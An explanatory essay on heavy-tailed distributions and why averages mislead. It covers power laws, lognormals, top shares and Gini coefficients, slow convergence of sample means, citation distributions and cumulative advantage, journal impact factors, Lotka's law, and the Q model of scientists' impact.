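# Power-law distributions of impact in research and product use, and what they imply for evaluating AI tools and research programmes

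## Heavy-tailed distributions and why averages mislead

Adults differ little in height. The average man in the United States is 69.0 inches (175 cm) tall and the average woman 63.5 inches, according to the CDC's *Body Measurements*. The tallest man on record measured 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. Citation counts vary much more. Among scientific papers from 1981 that had more than 100 citations by June 1997, about one in 110 had more than 1,000, according to the curve that best fits the data. Newman (2005), *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, includes both the height records and the citation data.

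The difference matters most for totals. Even if every man in the tallest 1% matched the 272 cm record, that group would account for only about 1.5% of the combined height of all men. The most cited 1% of papers can easily receive 10% or more of all citations. For many other quantities in research and product use, a small share of papers, inventions, songs or users also accounts for much of the total. Yet people who evaluate a research programme or a software tool tend to report an average, as they would for height.

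### Power laws and lognormals

In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are common enough to make up much of the total. The "tail" is the far end of the distribution, where the largest values lie. Mathematicians use several stricter definitions, which don't always classify a distribution the same way. Max Daniel lists eight in *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'*. One requires infinite variance (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Another requires only that when the sum of several values is extremely large, one huge value is almost always the reason. The lognormal distribution, described below, meets the second of these definitions but not the first.

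The best-known heavy-tailed distribution is the power law, or Pareto distribution, in which

share of cases above x = (m/x)^α

Here m is the minimum value and α is the tail exponent, which sets how fast the tail thins. With α = 2, a quarter of cases exceed 2m, a sixteenth exceed 4m and 1% exceed 10m. Doubling x divides the share of cases above x by 2^α whatever the starting value, a property that no other distribution has. Newman points out that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. Usually the formula holds only above some threshold, which is then taken as m. For the 1981 papers, the threshold is 100 citations and α is about 2.04.

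The tail exponent also determines whether the mean and the variance are finite. We can sort the cases into bands, from m to 2m, from 2m to 4m and so on. Each band has 2^α times fewer cases than the one before, but its cases are twice as large, so its contribution to the mean is 2^(1−α) times the previous band's. If α is above 1, the contributions shrink and the mean is αm/(α − 1). If α is at most 1, they don't shrink, and the mean is infinite. The variance depends on squared sizes, so its factor is 2^(2−α), and it is infinite whenever α is at most 2.

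Any actual data set has a finite average, but when the underlying distribution has an infinite mean, that average is, on Newman's account, no reliable guide to the average of the next data set, because occasionally a case turns up that is far larger than everything before it. Newman's fits give tail exponents of about 0.8, low enough for an infinite mean, for both the intensity of solar flares and the deadliness of wars. Klebanov and Kuvaeva (2023), in *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences*, worked out what would follow for journals if citations had a tail exponent below 1. A journal's impact factor, its average number of citations per paper, would rise because the journal published more papers, with no change in their quality. Newman's estimate for citations is about 2, well outside that range, so the model illustrates an infinite mean better than it describes journals.

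Anyone comparing exponents across papers has to check which exponent each paper reports. Many report the exponent of the density (the curve that gives the relative frequency of each value), which is always α + 1, where α is the tail exponent. Newman does this, so the review gives 3.04 for citations, and the tail exponent is 2.04. Among papers above the 100-citation threshold, a tail exponent of 2.04 implies that the top 1% have 9.6% of the citations. Mistaking 3.04 for the tail exponent would give 4.5%.

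The other common distribution in this field is the lognormal. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the bell curve, which tends to happen when the quantity is the product of many independent factors. The distribution's shape depends only on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. At σ = 1, about two thirds of cases lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median, and at σ = 2, within a factor of 7.4. The mean and variance are finite at every σ, but a lognormal with a large σ can look like a power law over a wide range, and statistical tests often cannot distinguish the two.

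### Top share and the Gini coefficient

The top share is the fraction of the total that comes from the largest 1% or 10% of cases. For a power law it follows in a few steps from the formula above. The top fraction p begins at the value x where (m/x)^α = p, which is x = m·p^(−1/α). Cases above that value again follow a power law with the same α, so their mean is αx/(α − 1). Multiply by p, divide by the overall mean αm/(α − 1), and most of the terms cancel:

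share held by the top p = p^(1−1/α)

At α = 1.16 the top 20% of cases hold 0.2^0.138, or 80%, of the total. This is the "80/20 rule", which goes back to Vilfredo Pareto's observation that a fifth of the population owned four fifths of the land in Italy. The same split applies within the top fifth, so the top 4% of cases hold 64% of the total. The top 1% hold about 53%, as Taleb and Douady (2014) note in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*.

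For a lognormal the corresponding formula uses Φ, the cumulative bell curve, and its inverse:

share held by the top p = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) − σ)

For p = 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Subtracting σ = 1 leaves 1.33, and 9% of the bell curve lies beyond that point.

The Gini coefficient condenses the whole distribution into one number. It is based on the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of the total held by the bottom fraction of cases, ranked from smallest to largest. The Gini is twice the area between this curve and the straight line of perfect equality, so it runs from 0, when all cases are equal, to nearly 1, when one case has everything. For a power law it is 1/(2α − 1), and for a lognormal it is 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1. *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) gives the lognormal formula and the Lorenz curve from which the top share above follows.

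| Distribution | Top 1% holds | Top 10% holds | Gini | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 0.1 | 1.3% | 12% | 0.06 | 1.005 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 39% | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 76% | 0.84 | 7.4 |
| Power law, α = 3 | 5% | 22% | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 10% | 32% | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 22% | 46% | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| Power law, α = 1.16 | 53% | 73% | 0.76 | 4.0 |

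Every row is heavy-tailed under at least one of the standard definitions, yet the share of the total held by the top 1% ranges from 1.3% to 53%. The label alone is therefore almost no guide to how concentrated a quantity is. A lognormal with σ = 0.1, for example, is practically a bell curve. Knowing whether the variance is infinite doesn't help much either. A power law with α = 1.5 has infinite variance and a lognormal with σ = 2 has finite variance, but the lognormal is more concentrated on every measure in the table. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, concludes that the long dispute over whether wealth is lognormal or Pareto makes little practical difference, since a lognormal behaves like a bell curve at low σ and much like a power law at high σ.

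Distributions with similar Gini coefficients can still differ in how much the top cases hold. The Gini is about 0.5 for both the lognormal with σ = 1 and the power law with α = 1.5, but the top 1% holds 9% of the total in the lognormal and 22% in the power law. The top share is therefore more useful for judging how much depends on a handful of cases.

### The mean is not the typical case

The median is the value that half of the cases exceed. For heights, it is nearly equal to the mean. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the mean is higher than the median, sometimes much higher, because the largest values are much further from the median than the smallest. If the median paper has 10 citations, a paper with 100 is 90 above the median, while a paper with 1 is only 9 below it.

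For a lognormal distribution, the ratio of mean to median is exp(σ²/2). It is 1.6 at σ = 1, 7.4 at σ = 2 and 90 at σ = 3. Because the exponent depends on the square of σ, a modest increase in spread can turn a small gap between mean and median into a very large one.

When a distribution has a heavy upper tail, most cases are below average. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, calculated the proportions for losses, and the mirror image holds for gains: 69% of cases fall below the mean for a lognormal with σ = 1, 84% with σ = 2, and over 90% for an 80/20 power law. If a report states that users of a product save an average of an hour a week, and the savings follow that power law, more than nine in ten users save less than an hour. The average would be accurate but would mislead someone deciding whether to adopt the product.

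The median misleads in the other direction, by understating the total. For a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, multiplying the median by the number of cases would understate the total by a factor of 7.4.

### How slowly the sample mean settles

Evaluators rarely see every case, so they use the average of a sample to estimate the true mean. If the variance is finite, the expected squared error of that estimate is the variance divided by the sample size n, a textbook result that *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) starts from. The typical error therefore shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data.

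For a power law with α between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and this rule fails. The typical error of the mean instead shrinks as n^(1/α−1), which follows from Taleb's formula for how errors accumulate in a sum. At α = 1.5 the error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. Halving it takes 32 times as much data at α = 1.25 and about 150 times as much at α = 1.16.

A rough calculation shows why the error shrinks at this rate. A fraction 1/n of all cases exceed the value m·n^(1/α), so a sample of n cases contains about one that large, and the largest case is roughly this size. Dividing by n gives its contribution to the sample mean, m·n^(1/α−1), which shrinks at the same rate as the error. The estimate is therefore uncertain mainly because nobody knows how large the largest case will be.

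Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) expresses the slow rate as the number of observations needed for a mean as stable as that of 30 observations from a bell curve of the same scale. For a one-sided distribution, this number is 737 with α = 1.5 and 1.9 million with α = 1.25. For the 80/20 case it is around 10^11, more than the number of people who have ever used any product. The exact figure is unreliable because the number rises extremely fast as α approaches 1, and nobody measures α precisely enough to determine it.

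A finite variance restores the four-times rule, but a usable estimate can still require a very large sample. Suppose an evaluator wants the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, to be 10% of the mean. For a lognormal distribution, this takes about 170 cases with σ = 1, 5,400 with σ = 2, and 810,000 with σ = 3.

A better estimator than the sample mean can only partly solve the problem. Cherapanamjeri, Tripuraneni and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Mean Estimation without a Variance*, proved a lower bound on the error of any estimator when the variance may be infinite and nothing else about the distribution's form is known. For tails corresponding to α near 1.5, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/3), the same rate as for the sample mean. Their estimator reaches the bound, and its advantage over the sample mean is better protection against the occasional wildly wrong estimate.

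If we assume a power law, we can estimate α from the whole sample and compute the mean as αm/(α − 1), which *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* recommends over averaging the observations. Newman estimates α as n divided by the sum of ln(x/m) over all cases, with a standard error of α/√n. With 1,000 cases and α = 1.5, the resulting mean has a standard error of about 6%. The method works because the estimated mean accounts for large cases that the sample happens not to contain. But this is an extrapolation, and it fails if the tail thins out beyond the data, as a lognormal's does. The estimate is also less precise when α is close to 1, where the method would help most. With 1,000 cases and α = 1.16, estimates of α one standard error above and below give means of 6.1m and 9.1m.

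### Samples that miss the largest cases

A small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution usually contains few or none of the very largest cases, so its mean is too low, but if it does contain one, its mean is too high, often by a wide margin. When the true mean is finite, these errors cancel on average over many samples. The sample mean is therefore technically unbiased, and *Sampling from naturally truncated power laws* (2009) finds no systematic shift for α above 1. But an evaluator normally has only one sample. In large samples from a power law with α between 1 and 2, collecting more data makes the shortfall smaller but no less likely, because the chance that the sample mean is too low settles at 1/α, which is two in three at α = 1.5 and 86% at α = 1.16.

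When α is below 1, a sample's mean usually falls far short of the population mean. *Sampling from naturally truncated power laws* calculates the probability that a sample's mean exceeds the population mean when the population is large but finite, and so does have a mean. In its worked case, that probability is about 6% for a sample of 1% of the population.

Measured top shares are also unreliable, and they are systematically too low. Taleb and Douady simulated a power law with α = 1.1, for which the top 1% holds 66% of the total. The measured share averaged 41% in samples of 1,000, 58% in samples of a million and 61% in samples of 100 million. They also proved that pooling several groups gives, on average, a higher top share than the weighted average of the groups' own top shares. A product's measured concentration may therefore rise as its user base grows even if the underlying distribution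 has not changed, and a large data set will tend to look more unequal than a small one.

Analysts often discard extreme values as outliers before taking an average, which makes matters worse. With a lognormal distribution at σ = 2, dropping the top 1% of cases removes 37% of the total. Checking whether an extreme value is a clerical error is reasonable, as *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* allows, but removing a real value changes the quantity being studied. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) finds that subtracting a fixed safety margin from the sample mean is also inadequate under heavy tails, because a single outlier can shift the mean a long way and such outliers are far more common than under thin tails.

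### When the average is the right target

The mean is still the right quantity for decisions that depend on a total, because the total equals the mean times the number of cases. A funder who wants the most value from a portfolio of projects should want the mean, as should a company that wants to know how much computing capacity its users will need. The median would be a poor substitute, since it is the same whether the best project is worth ten times as much as the typical one or ten thousand times as much. However, the mean is hard to estimate from limited data, and it can mislead readers who take it to describe the typical case.

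In a hypothetical steady research programme, every project is worth 2 units. In a risky one, project values follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and σ = 2, so their mean is 7.4. About 64% of the risky projects are worth less than 2 units, so a reviewer who compared typical projects would pick the steady programme. If each ran thousands of projects, the risky programme would produce about 3.7 times as much value.

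Suppose the reviewer compares totals but has only ten projects from each programme. The steady programme's ten are worth 20 in total. The risky programme's ten have an expected total of 74, but there is an even chance that no single project is worth more than 20, and in that case their total averages only about 24. So half the time, a reviewer using the right measure would still see little difference between the programmes.

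## Citations to scientific papers

Citations form one of the best-documented heavy-tailed distributions, because every paper lists the earlier work it draws on and large indexes collect those lists. In 1965, Derek de Solla Price used one of the first indexes to count the citations that papers received in a single year. About 35% of papers received none and another 49% received exactly one. The top 1% received about 12 each, and since the average was close to one, they received about 12% of all citations. Among the most cited papers, the number of papers fell roughly as a power law in the number of citations. Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, gives Price's density exponent as 2.5 to 3, which makes the tail exponent α 1.5 to 2.

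### Cumulative advantage

In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), Price proposed an explanation called cumulative advantage, in which a paper that already has many citations is more likely to receive the next one. He illustrated it with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. A player who draws red succeeds, puts the ball back, adds another red one and draws again. A player who draws black stops. Half of all players fail on the first draw, but a player with one success has a two-in-three chance of another, and a player with nine has a ten-in-eleven chance. The share of players with at least n successes is 1/(n + 1), which is a power-law tail with α = 1, even though the players differ only in luck.

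For citations, Price let the literature grow. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, gives a general form of the model:

- Papers appear one at a time, and each cites c earlier papers on average.
- Each reference goes to an earlier paper with probability proportional to k + a, where k is the number of citations that paper already has and a is a positive constant. Without the constant, no paper could receive its first citation.

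The exponent follows in a few steps. After n papers there are about cn citations, so the sum of k + a over all papers is (c + a)n. The next paper's c references bring a paper with k citations an expected c(k + a)/((c + a)n) new ones. So each time the literature grows by 1%, every paper's k + a grows by about c/(c + a) of 1%. For the i-th paper to appear, k + a starts at a, and by the time there are n papers it has reached, on average,

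k + a = a(n/i)^(c/(c+a))

Solving for i/n shows that the share of papers whose k + a exceeds x is (a/x)^(1+a/c). That is a power law with

α = 1 + a/c

This shortcut ignores chance differences between papers of the same age. *Socio-economic inequalities* (Chatterjee, 2014) works through the full solution for a = 1, which has the same exponent.

Price set a = 1, which counts a paper's publication as its first citation. With 15 references per paper, α would then be about 1.07, a much heavier tail than anyone has measured for science as a whole. An α of about 2 requires a to be about as large as c, so a new paper must attract references as if it already had some 15 citations. The advantage of being well cited is therefore considerably weaker than Price assumed.

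### Why early papers gain

In the formula for k + a, papers differ only in i, their place in the order of publication. The earliest papers in a field receive citations because there is little else to cite, and cumulative advantage then multiplies their lead. If the model is right, the most cited papers are mostly the oldest, whatever their content.

Newman tested this on 2,407 physics papers about the theory of networks, a field that grew from almost nothing after 1998. The earliest 10% of papers averaged 101 citations, the next 10% averaged 26, and the most recent 10% averaged 0.08. Newman's fit to the overall distribution has α = 1.28 and a = 6.38. For a field of this size, the formula with these values predicts roughly 120 citations for the earliest 10% and 22 for the next 10%. These predictions are close to the observed averages, but the data set somewhat exaggerates the early papers'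 lead because Newman built it from five early, well-cited papers and the papers that cite them.

The first paper in a field may do even better. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) applies an older version of the process to the paper that founded the study of scale-free networks (networks in which the number of links per node follows a power law). The founding paper had 9.8 times as many citations as the trend among 692 later papers on the topic would imply, and the model predicted 9.5 times as many.

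The model fits other fields less well. Newman found a strong first-mover effect in the physics of "strange matter" but none in research on adult neural stem cells, probably because that research was part of an established field rather than the start of a new one. Even in network theory, a few late papers had far more citations than the model predicts.

A correlation between past and future citations doesn't establish cumulative advantage. Suppose each paper attracts citations at its own constant rate, depending on its quality or topic, and nobody pays attention to earlier counts. Papers with many citations so far will still tend to collect many next year, as Traag points out, because both numbers reflect the same rate. The skew in citations might then come entirely from a skew in the rates. How researchers find papers provides some independent support for cumulative advantage. Many follow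 reference lists, and a paper with twice as many citations appears on twice as many lists, so these researchers favour well-cited papers even without looking up citation counts.

Differences between papers clearly matter too. Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, picked out 89 physics papers from 1984 that each had 30 or 31 citations by the end of 1986. In Price's model these papers have almost equal prospects, since a paper's chance of gaining its next citation depends only on how many it already has. By 2008 their totals ranged from 40 to 2,254. Chance would produce some spread, but each paper's citation rate was fairly steady from year to year, so the differences between papers were lasting.

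Later models therefore combine cumulative advantage with ageing and a separate rate λ for each paper. In one model that Traag reviews, a paper's eventual citation count is proportional to e^λ − 1. The counts are close to lognormal if λ is normally distributed across papers, but have a power-law tail if λ is exponentially distributed. So even a correct account of how papers gain citations would not by itself determine the form of the distribution.

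### Testing for a power law

Many claims of a power law relied on a plot with two logarithmic axes. A power law gives a straight line on such a plot, but other distributions look nearly straight over a limited range. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) plots 100 values drawn from each of a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three look roughly straight. Fitting a line to a histogram also gives poor estimates of the exponent α. For simulated data with a true α of 1.5, this method gave estimates of 0.4 to 0.5, which would wrongly imply an infinite mean.

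Their alternative has four steps:

1. Choose a trial cut-off, set aside every case below it, and estimate α from the rest by maximum likelihood. This method picks the value of α under which the observed data are most probable.
2. Measure the largest gap between the fitted cumulative curve and the cumulative curve of the data. Repeat this for other cut-offs and keep the one with the smallest gap. A cut-off that is too low lets in cases that don't follow the power law, and one that is too high wastes data.
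3. Simulate many data sets (about 2,500 for a p-value accurate to two decimal places) that follow the fitted power law above the cut-off and resemble the real data below it. Put each through the first two steps. The p-value is the share of simulated sets with a larger gap than the real one, and the power law fails if p is 0.1 or less.
4. Fit rival distributions to the same tail and compare how probable the data are under each. A second p-value indicates whether chance could explain the difference.

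In the third step, a high p-value supports the power law, which is the reverse of the usual convention. But it shows only that the power law is plausible, and with few cases in the tail, almost any distribution passes this test.

Clauset and colleagues applied the method to 24 data sets, including one of 415,229 papers from 1981 with their citations up to June 1997. For citations, the best cut-off was 160 and α was 2.16, slightly steeper than Newman's earlier estimate of 2.04 with a cut-off of 100. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test, with a p-value of 0.20. The comparison test could not separate it from a lognormal (p = 0.89) but ruled out an exponential tail. Clauset and colleagues concluded that a power law and a lognormal were equally plausible for citations. Only 3,455 papers, fewer than 1% of the total, lay above the cut-off, so the power law would not have described the rest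 even if it had clearly fitted the tail better than the lognormal.

Seventeen of their 24 data sets were consistent with a power law, but they found the case truly convincing only for word frequencies in *Moby Dick*.

### Later evidence on citations

Golosovsky and Solomon counted citations up to July 2008 for 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s. A lognormal distribution fitted papers with up to 400 citations, which made up 99.7% of the total. Price's distribution, with α = 2.15, fitted those with up to about 1,000. Above that, 190 papers had more citations than either curve predicted, and the excess grew with the citation count. Golosovsky and Solomon call these papers "runaways". Most physics papers stop gaining citations after 15 to 20 years, but the runaways kept gaining them. For papers with more than 1,000 citations, the correlation between one year's citations and the next year's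 exceeded 0.9. Their simulation produced runaways only when it included this persistence.

This is good evidence against both simple curves at the extreme, but it doesn't show that citations within a single specialty have such a heavy tail, because the data pooled ten years and 82 journals. Mixing lognormals with different means produces a heavier tail than any of them has alone. Traag's review concludes that citations are approximately lognormal and that the power-law tails mostly come from such mixtures.

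A much larger study supports the role of mixing. Yun, Ahn and Lee (2018), in *On the Heterogeneous Distributions in Paper Citations*, analysed 42,423,644 Scopus records from 1996 to 2016. They compared how well six distributions fit the citations papers gained in each calendar year, rather than running totals. When all of science was pooled, no single distribution fit best. Within 27 broad subject areas, a lognormal fit best in 64% of the combinations of area, publication year and citation year. Within 309 narrower categories, it fit best in 73%.

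But the result reversed when Yun and colleagues divided each paper's citations by the average for papers from the same journal and year. A power law with an exponential cut-off (one whose extreme tail thins faster than a pure power law's) then fit best in 83% of cases in the narrow categories and 92% in the broad ones, with α around 1.3. Whether citations follow a power law therefore depends on which papers an analyst pools and what the analyst divides their citations by.

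### What the form changes in practice

The choice between Price's distribution and a lognormal hardly matters for ordinary comparisons. Golosovsky and Solomon fitted both to 353,268 *Physical Review* papers, and the data lay between the two curves. Under either curve, about three quarters of papers fall below the mean, and the predicted numbers of papers with more than 100 citations differ by no more than a quarter.

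The two curves separate at higher citation counts. The power law implies about twice as many papers with more than 1,000 citations, and more than 50 times as many with over 10,000. The curves therefore give very different estimates of the chance that a paper will receive more citations than any yet observed. Clauset and colleagues make the same point about earthquakes, that two curves which are indistinguishable within the data can disagree enormously beyond it. A funder who needs such an estimate should calculate it under both curves and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

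### Why a journal's mean says little about a paper

The journal impact factor is the best-known average in research evaluation. Its standard form is the average number of citations that a journal's papers from the previous two years receive in a given year. Hiring and grant committees have often used it as a shortcut for judging individual papers.

Because citations are skewed, a journal's average citation count is an unreliable guide to its individual papers. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (Rodríguez Navarro and Brito, 2018) reviews many studies in which about 70% of papers have fewer citations than the mean of their group, close to what a lognormal distribution with σ = 1 implies. Traag describes research that found roughly lognormal distributions within single journals as well. Most papers in a journal therefore have fewer citations than its average, and a few papers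 can largely determine that average. If a journal's 200 papers average 5 citations each, one more paper with 1,000 citations would roughly double the average.

Citation counts vary widely within a journal, so differences between journals' means are a weak guide to how individual papers compare. Suppose one journal's mean is twice another's, and citations in both are lognormal with σ = 1.1. A random paper from the journal with the lower mean will still have more citations than a random paper from the other about a third of the time.

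The journal does help somewhat in predicting a paper's citations. Yun and colleagues found that a paper's citations in one year correlated strongly with its citations in later years, even a decade apart, and that the correlation almost vanished after they divided by the journal's average. They attribute this to the journal's prestige, which attracts early readers. However, selective journals also choose papers that would have been cited often anywhere, and the two explanations can't be told apart with these data. Either way, a journal's average only weakly predicts a new paper's citations, and it adds little once the paper has its own citation record.

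### Counting papers in the top tail

Evaluators increasingly use percentiles instead of mean citation counts. They rank all papers from the same field and year by citations, and count how many of an institution's papers are in the world's top 10% or top 1%. An institution performing at the world average would have 10% of its papers in the top 10%. The US National Science Board and the Leiden Ranking of universities both use such indicators. A paper with 9,000 citations counts the same as one just over the threshold, so a single outlier can't dominate the result.

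Counts of top-cited papers can also reveal differences that a mean understates. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito simulated two institutions with 500 papers each, in a field of 151,000 papers. Their lognormal parameters imply that the stronger institution's mean is about three times the weaker one's. But the stronger institution should have about 23 papers in the world's top 1%, and the weaker one about 0.5, a ratio of more than 40. In the simulation, the stronger institution's best paper ranked 4th in the world and the weaker one's ranked 730th.

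These counts are noisy. An average institution with 500 papers a year would average five in the top 1%, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. It could easily have two one year and eight the next with no change in the quality of its work. A department with 50 papers would usually have none or one. Counting the top 10% instead reduces the relative noise, since the larger institution would then average 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, but most of those papers are far from breakthroughs. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito complain that evaluators usually choose the cut-off percentage arbitrarily and set it too high, given how rare landmark papers are.

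Their solution is to estimate the chance of a breakthrough from all of an institution's papers. They rank each paper both within the institution and worldwide, fit a power law to the relation between the two ranks, and extend it to the very top of the world ranking. This uses far more data than a count of rare papers, but it assumes that breakthroughs lie on the same curve as ordinary papers. The dispute over runaways matters here because, if the most cited papers follow their own dynamics, as Golosovsky and Solomon argue, an institution's ordinary output is a less reliable guide to its chance of a breakthrough.

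Percentile counts also can't show whether an institution's top paper has 500 citations or 50,000. For a funder interested in total impact, that may be the most important fact about the institution.

### How well citations measure impact

Reasonable evidence suggests that citations track scientific importance in large groups. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito point out that citation indicators correlate with Nobel Prizes across countries and institutions, and that Nobel committees do not choose winners by counting citations. But a correlation across groups leaves room for large errors in individual cases, and they reject using citations to judge single papers or researchers. More fundamentally, Traag points out that nobody can observe research quality directly, so there is no independent measure to check citation counts against. Evaluation can also change the behaviour that an indicator measures,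 making a once-valid indicator less valid.

Some important papers, which bibliometricians call "sleeping beauties", go unnoticed for years. A famous example is the 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen. An evaluation five or ten years after publication would have missed its importance. Several discoveries that later won Nobel Prizes were also hard to publish and drew few citations at first.

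Very successful work can lose citations because researchers stop citing an idea's source once the idea becomes common knowledge. Economists who use the Nash equilibrium, for instance, often name John Nash without citing the original paper. Conversely, researchers cite some papers out of habit, because everyone else in the field does. Some continue to cite retracted papers, apparently without knowing about the retraction.

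Citation counts also depend on the size and growth of a field. A fast-growing field produces many new papers that cite earlier work, so its older papers collect more citations than equally good ones in a stable field. The usual correction is to divide a paper's count by the average for papers from the same field and year. Traag reports that one study found almost the same lognormal distribution in every field after this correction, with σ of about 1.1. A later study found that the correction was imperfect, because the overall top 10% did not include 10% of the papers from each field, as it would if the correction worked fully.

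Correcting for publication date, even imperfectly, can change which papers stand out. In Newman's network-theory data, the most cited paper had 2,623 citations, while one from 2006 had 63. But the 2006 paper was 7.2 standard deviations above the average for papers published around the same time, and the most cited paper was 7.1 above the average for its own period.

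## Differences in output between researchers

Some researchers write hundreds of papers, and many write only one. In *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, Alfred Lotka (1926) counted the works of chemists in the index *Chemical Abstracts* and of physicists in a set of historical tables. In both groups, the number of people with n works was about 1/n² of the number with one, a pattern known as Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with a single paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, puts the share of authors with only one paper at about 60%.

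The 2 in 1/n² is a density exponent, and α is one less, so α is about 1. Lotka's estimate for the chemists alone was 1.888, which makes α 0.89. A power law with α at or below 1 has an infinite mean, but careers are finite, so the tail cannot continue indefinitely. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, refitted the data on the 6,891 chemists and found that a power law with an exponential cut-off fits much better than a pure one. Under that fit, the average author wrote 3.3 papers, and the top 1%, with roughly 35 or more each, wrote about 17% of all papers. Lotka could hardly have found the cut-off, because he fitted his line to only the first 30 points of the chemists' curve, while the most prolific author had 346 papers. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, criticise this extreme truncation.

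An index of papers also leaves out everyone who wrote nothing. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, published a study of the staff of research laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) shows a typical case from that study, in which more than a third of the staff published no papers over four years and a very small fraction wrote a large part of the total. Shockley concluded that output was lognormal. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *The Science of Science*, show a lognormal fit for more than three million authors in a later database. Smolinsky did not test a lognormal on Lotka's chemists, so those data don't show which curve fits better.

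### Small advantages that multiply

Shockley found this spread odd, because people who compete at the same task usually perform almost equally well. In the 100-metre final at the 2016 Olympics, the first three runners finished within about 1% of each other. Shockley argued that to publish a paper, a researcher must succeed at eight tasks: identify a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and make the changes that referees require. Failure at any step means no paper, so the rate of publication is proportional to the product of the eight probabilities of success.

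If one researcher is 50% better than another at each of the eight factors, their output would be about 26 times as high (1.5^8), rather than 50% higher, because the factors multiply instead of averaging out. A single serious weakness reduces the benefit of strength in all the other factors.

The product is roughly lognormal because its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities approaches a bell curve. If the logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of 0.35, a person one standard deviation above the median at a task is about 1.4 times as good as the median. The product of eight such factors has σ = 1, and the top 1% of researchers write 9% of the papers. Someone 50% better than the median at all eight tasks would produce about 26 times the median output (1.5⁸). Only about one person in 16 million would be at least that good at every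 task, but about one in 1,700 would produce at least as much, usually by being far better at some tasks and ordinary at others.

These figures assume that the abilities are independent, and they also depend on how much each factor varies. If each pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.3, σ rises to about 1.8 and the top 1% write 29% of the papers. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15% of their mean. If every factor had that spread, the top 1% would produce only 1.6% of the total with two factors and a little under 3% with eight. Multiplication alone is therefore not enough to make output very unequal. Since no probability can exceed 1, output in Shockley's version also has a maximum, so its extreme tail must be thinner than a lognormal's. A lognormal fit is evidence for some multiplicative process, but not for this particular list of tasks.

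### The Q model

The number of papers a researcher publishes is a poor measure of the papers' value. Peter Higgs had published only 25 papers when he received the Nobel Prize at 84, while some laboratory technicians have their names on more than a hundred. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) instead measured impact by a paper's citations in its first ten years. It selected 2,887 of the 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, keeping those whose records spanned at least 20 years and included at least ten papers, with at least one every five years.

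Most of these physicists published their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first. They also published more papers in those years, which explains the timing without any advantage of youth. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers, leaving the publication dates unchanged, the timing of the most-cited papers followed the same pattern as in the real careers. The most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale forced him to retire.

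Wang and Barabási, who both co-wrote the 2016 paper, report the same pattern for the three most successful works of 20,040 scientists, 3,480 artists and 6,233 film directors. Nobel laureates seem to be an exception, since their prize-winning papers tend to come early. Wang and Barabási attribute this to a selection effect. The science prizes are not awarded posthumously, so a scientist who makes a great discovery late is less likely to live to receive one. The laureates' other highly cited papers fall at random.

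Random timing might suggest that success is entirely a matter of luck. To test this, Sinatra and colleagues built a model in which all papers draw their citations from the same distribution, so scientists differ only in how many papers they write. This model failed in two ways. The best papers of prolific scientists had more citations than their extra draws could explain. And physicists with a highly cited best paper tended to have well-cited other papers too. The alternative that fitted was

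citations = Q × p

Here Q is a fixed number for each scientist, and p is drawn at random for each paper from a distribution that all scientists share. To estimate Q, we average the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtract the average logarithm of p, and take the exponential. Because of the logarithms, one famous paper has little effect on the result. Q was also stable when Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. For 95% of them, Q changed no more than chance would produce.

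### Skill and luck

In the fitted model, the variance of the natural logarithm is 0.21 for Q and 0.93 for p, the luck of each paper, and the two are uncorrelated. For a single paper, Q accounts for 18% (0.21/1.14) of the variance in log citations, and luck accounts for the other 82%. Averaging over n papers divides the variance from luck by n, so Q accounts for just over half of the variance in scientists' averages with five papers each, and 82% with 20. The records of two established physicists therefore differ mainly because of lasting differences in Q, even though luck mostly determines which of their papers succeed.

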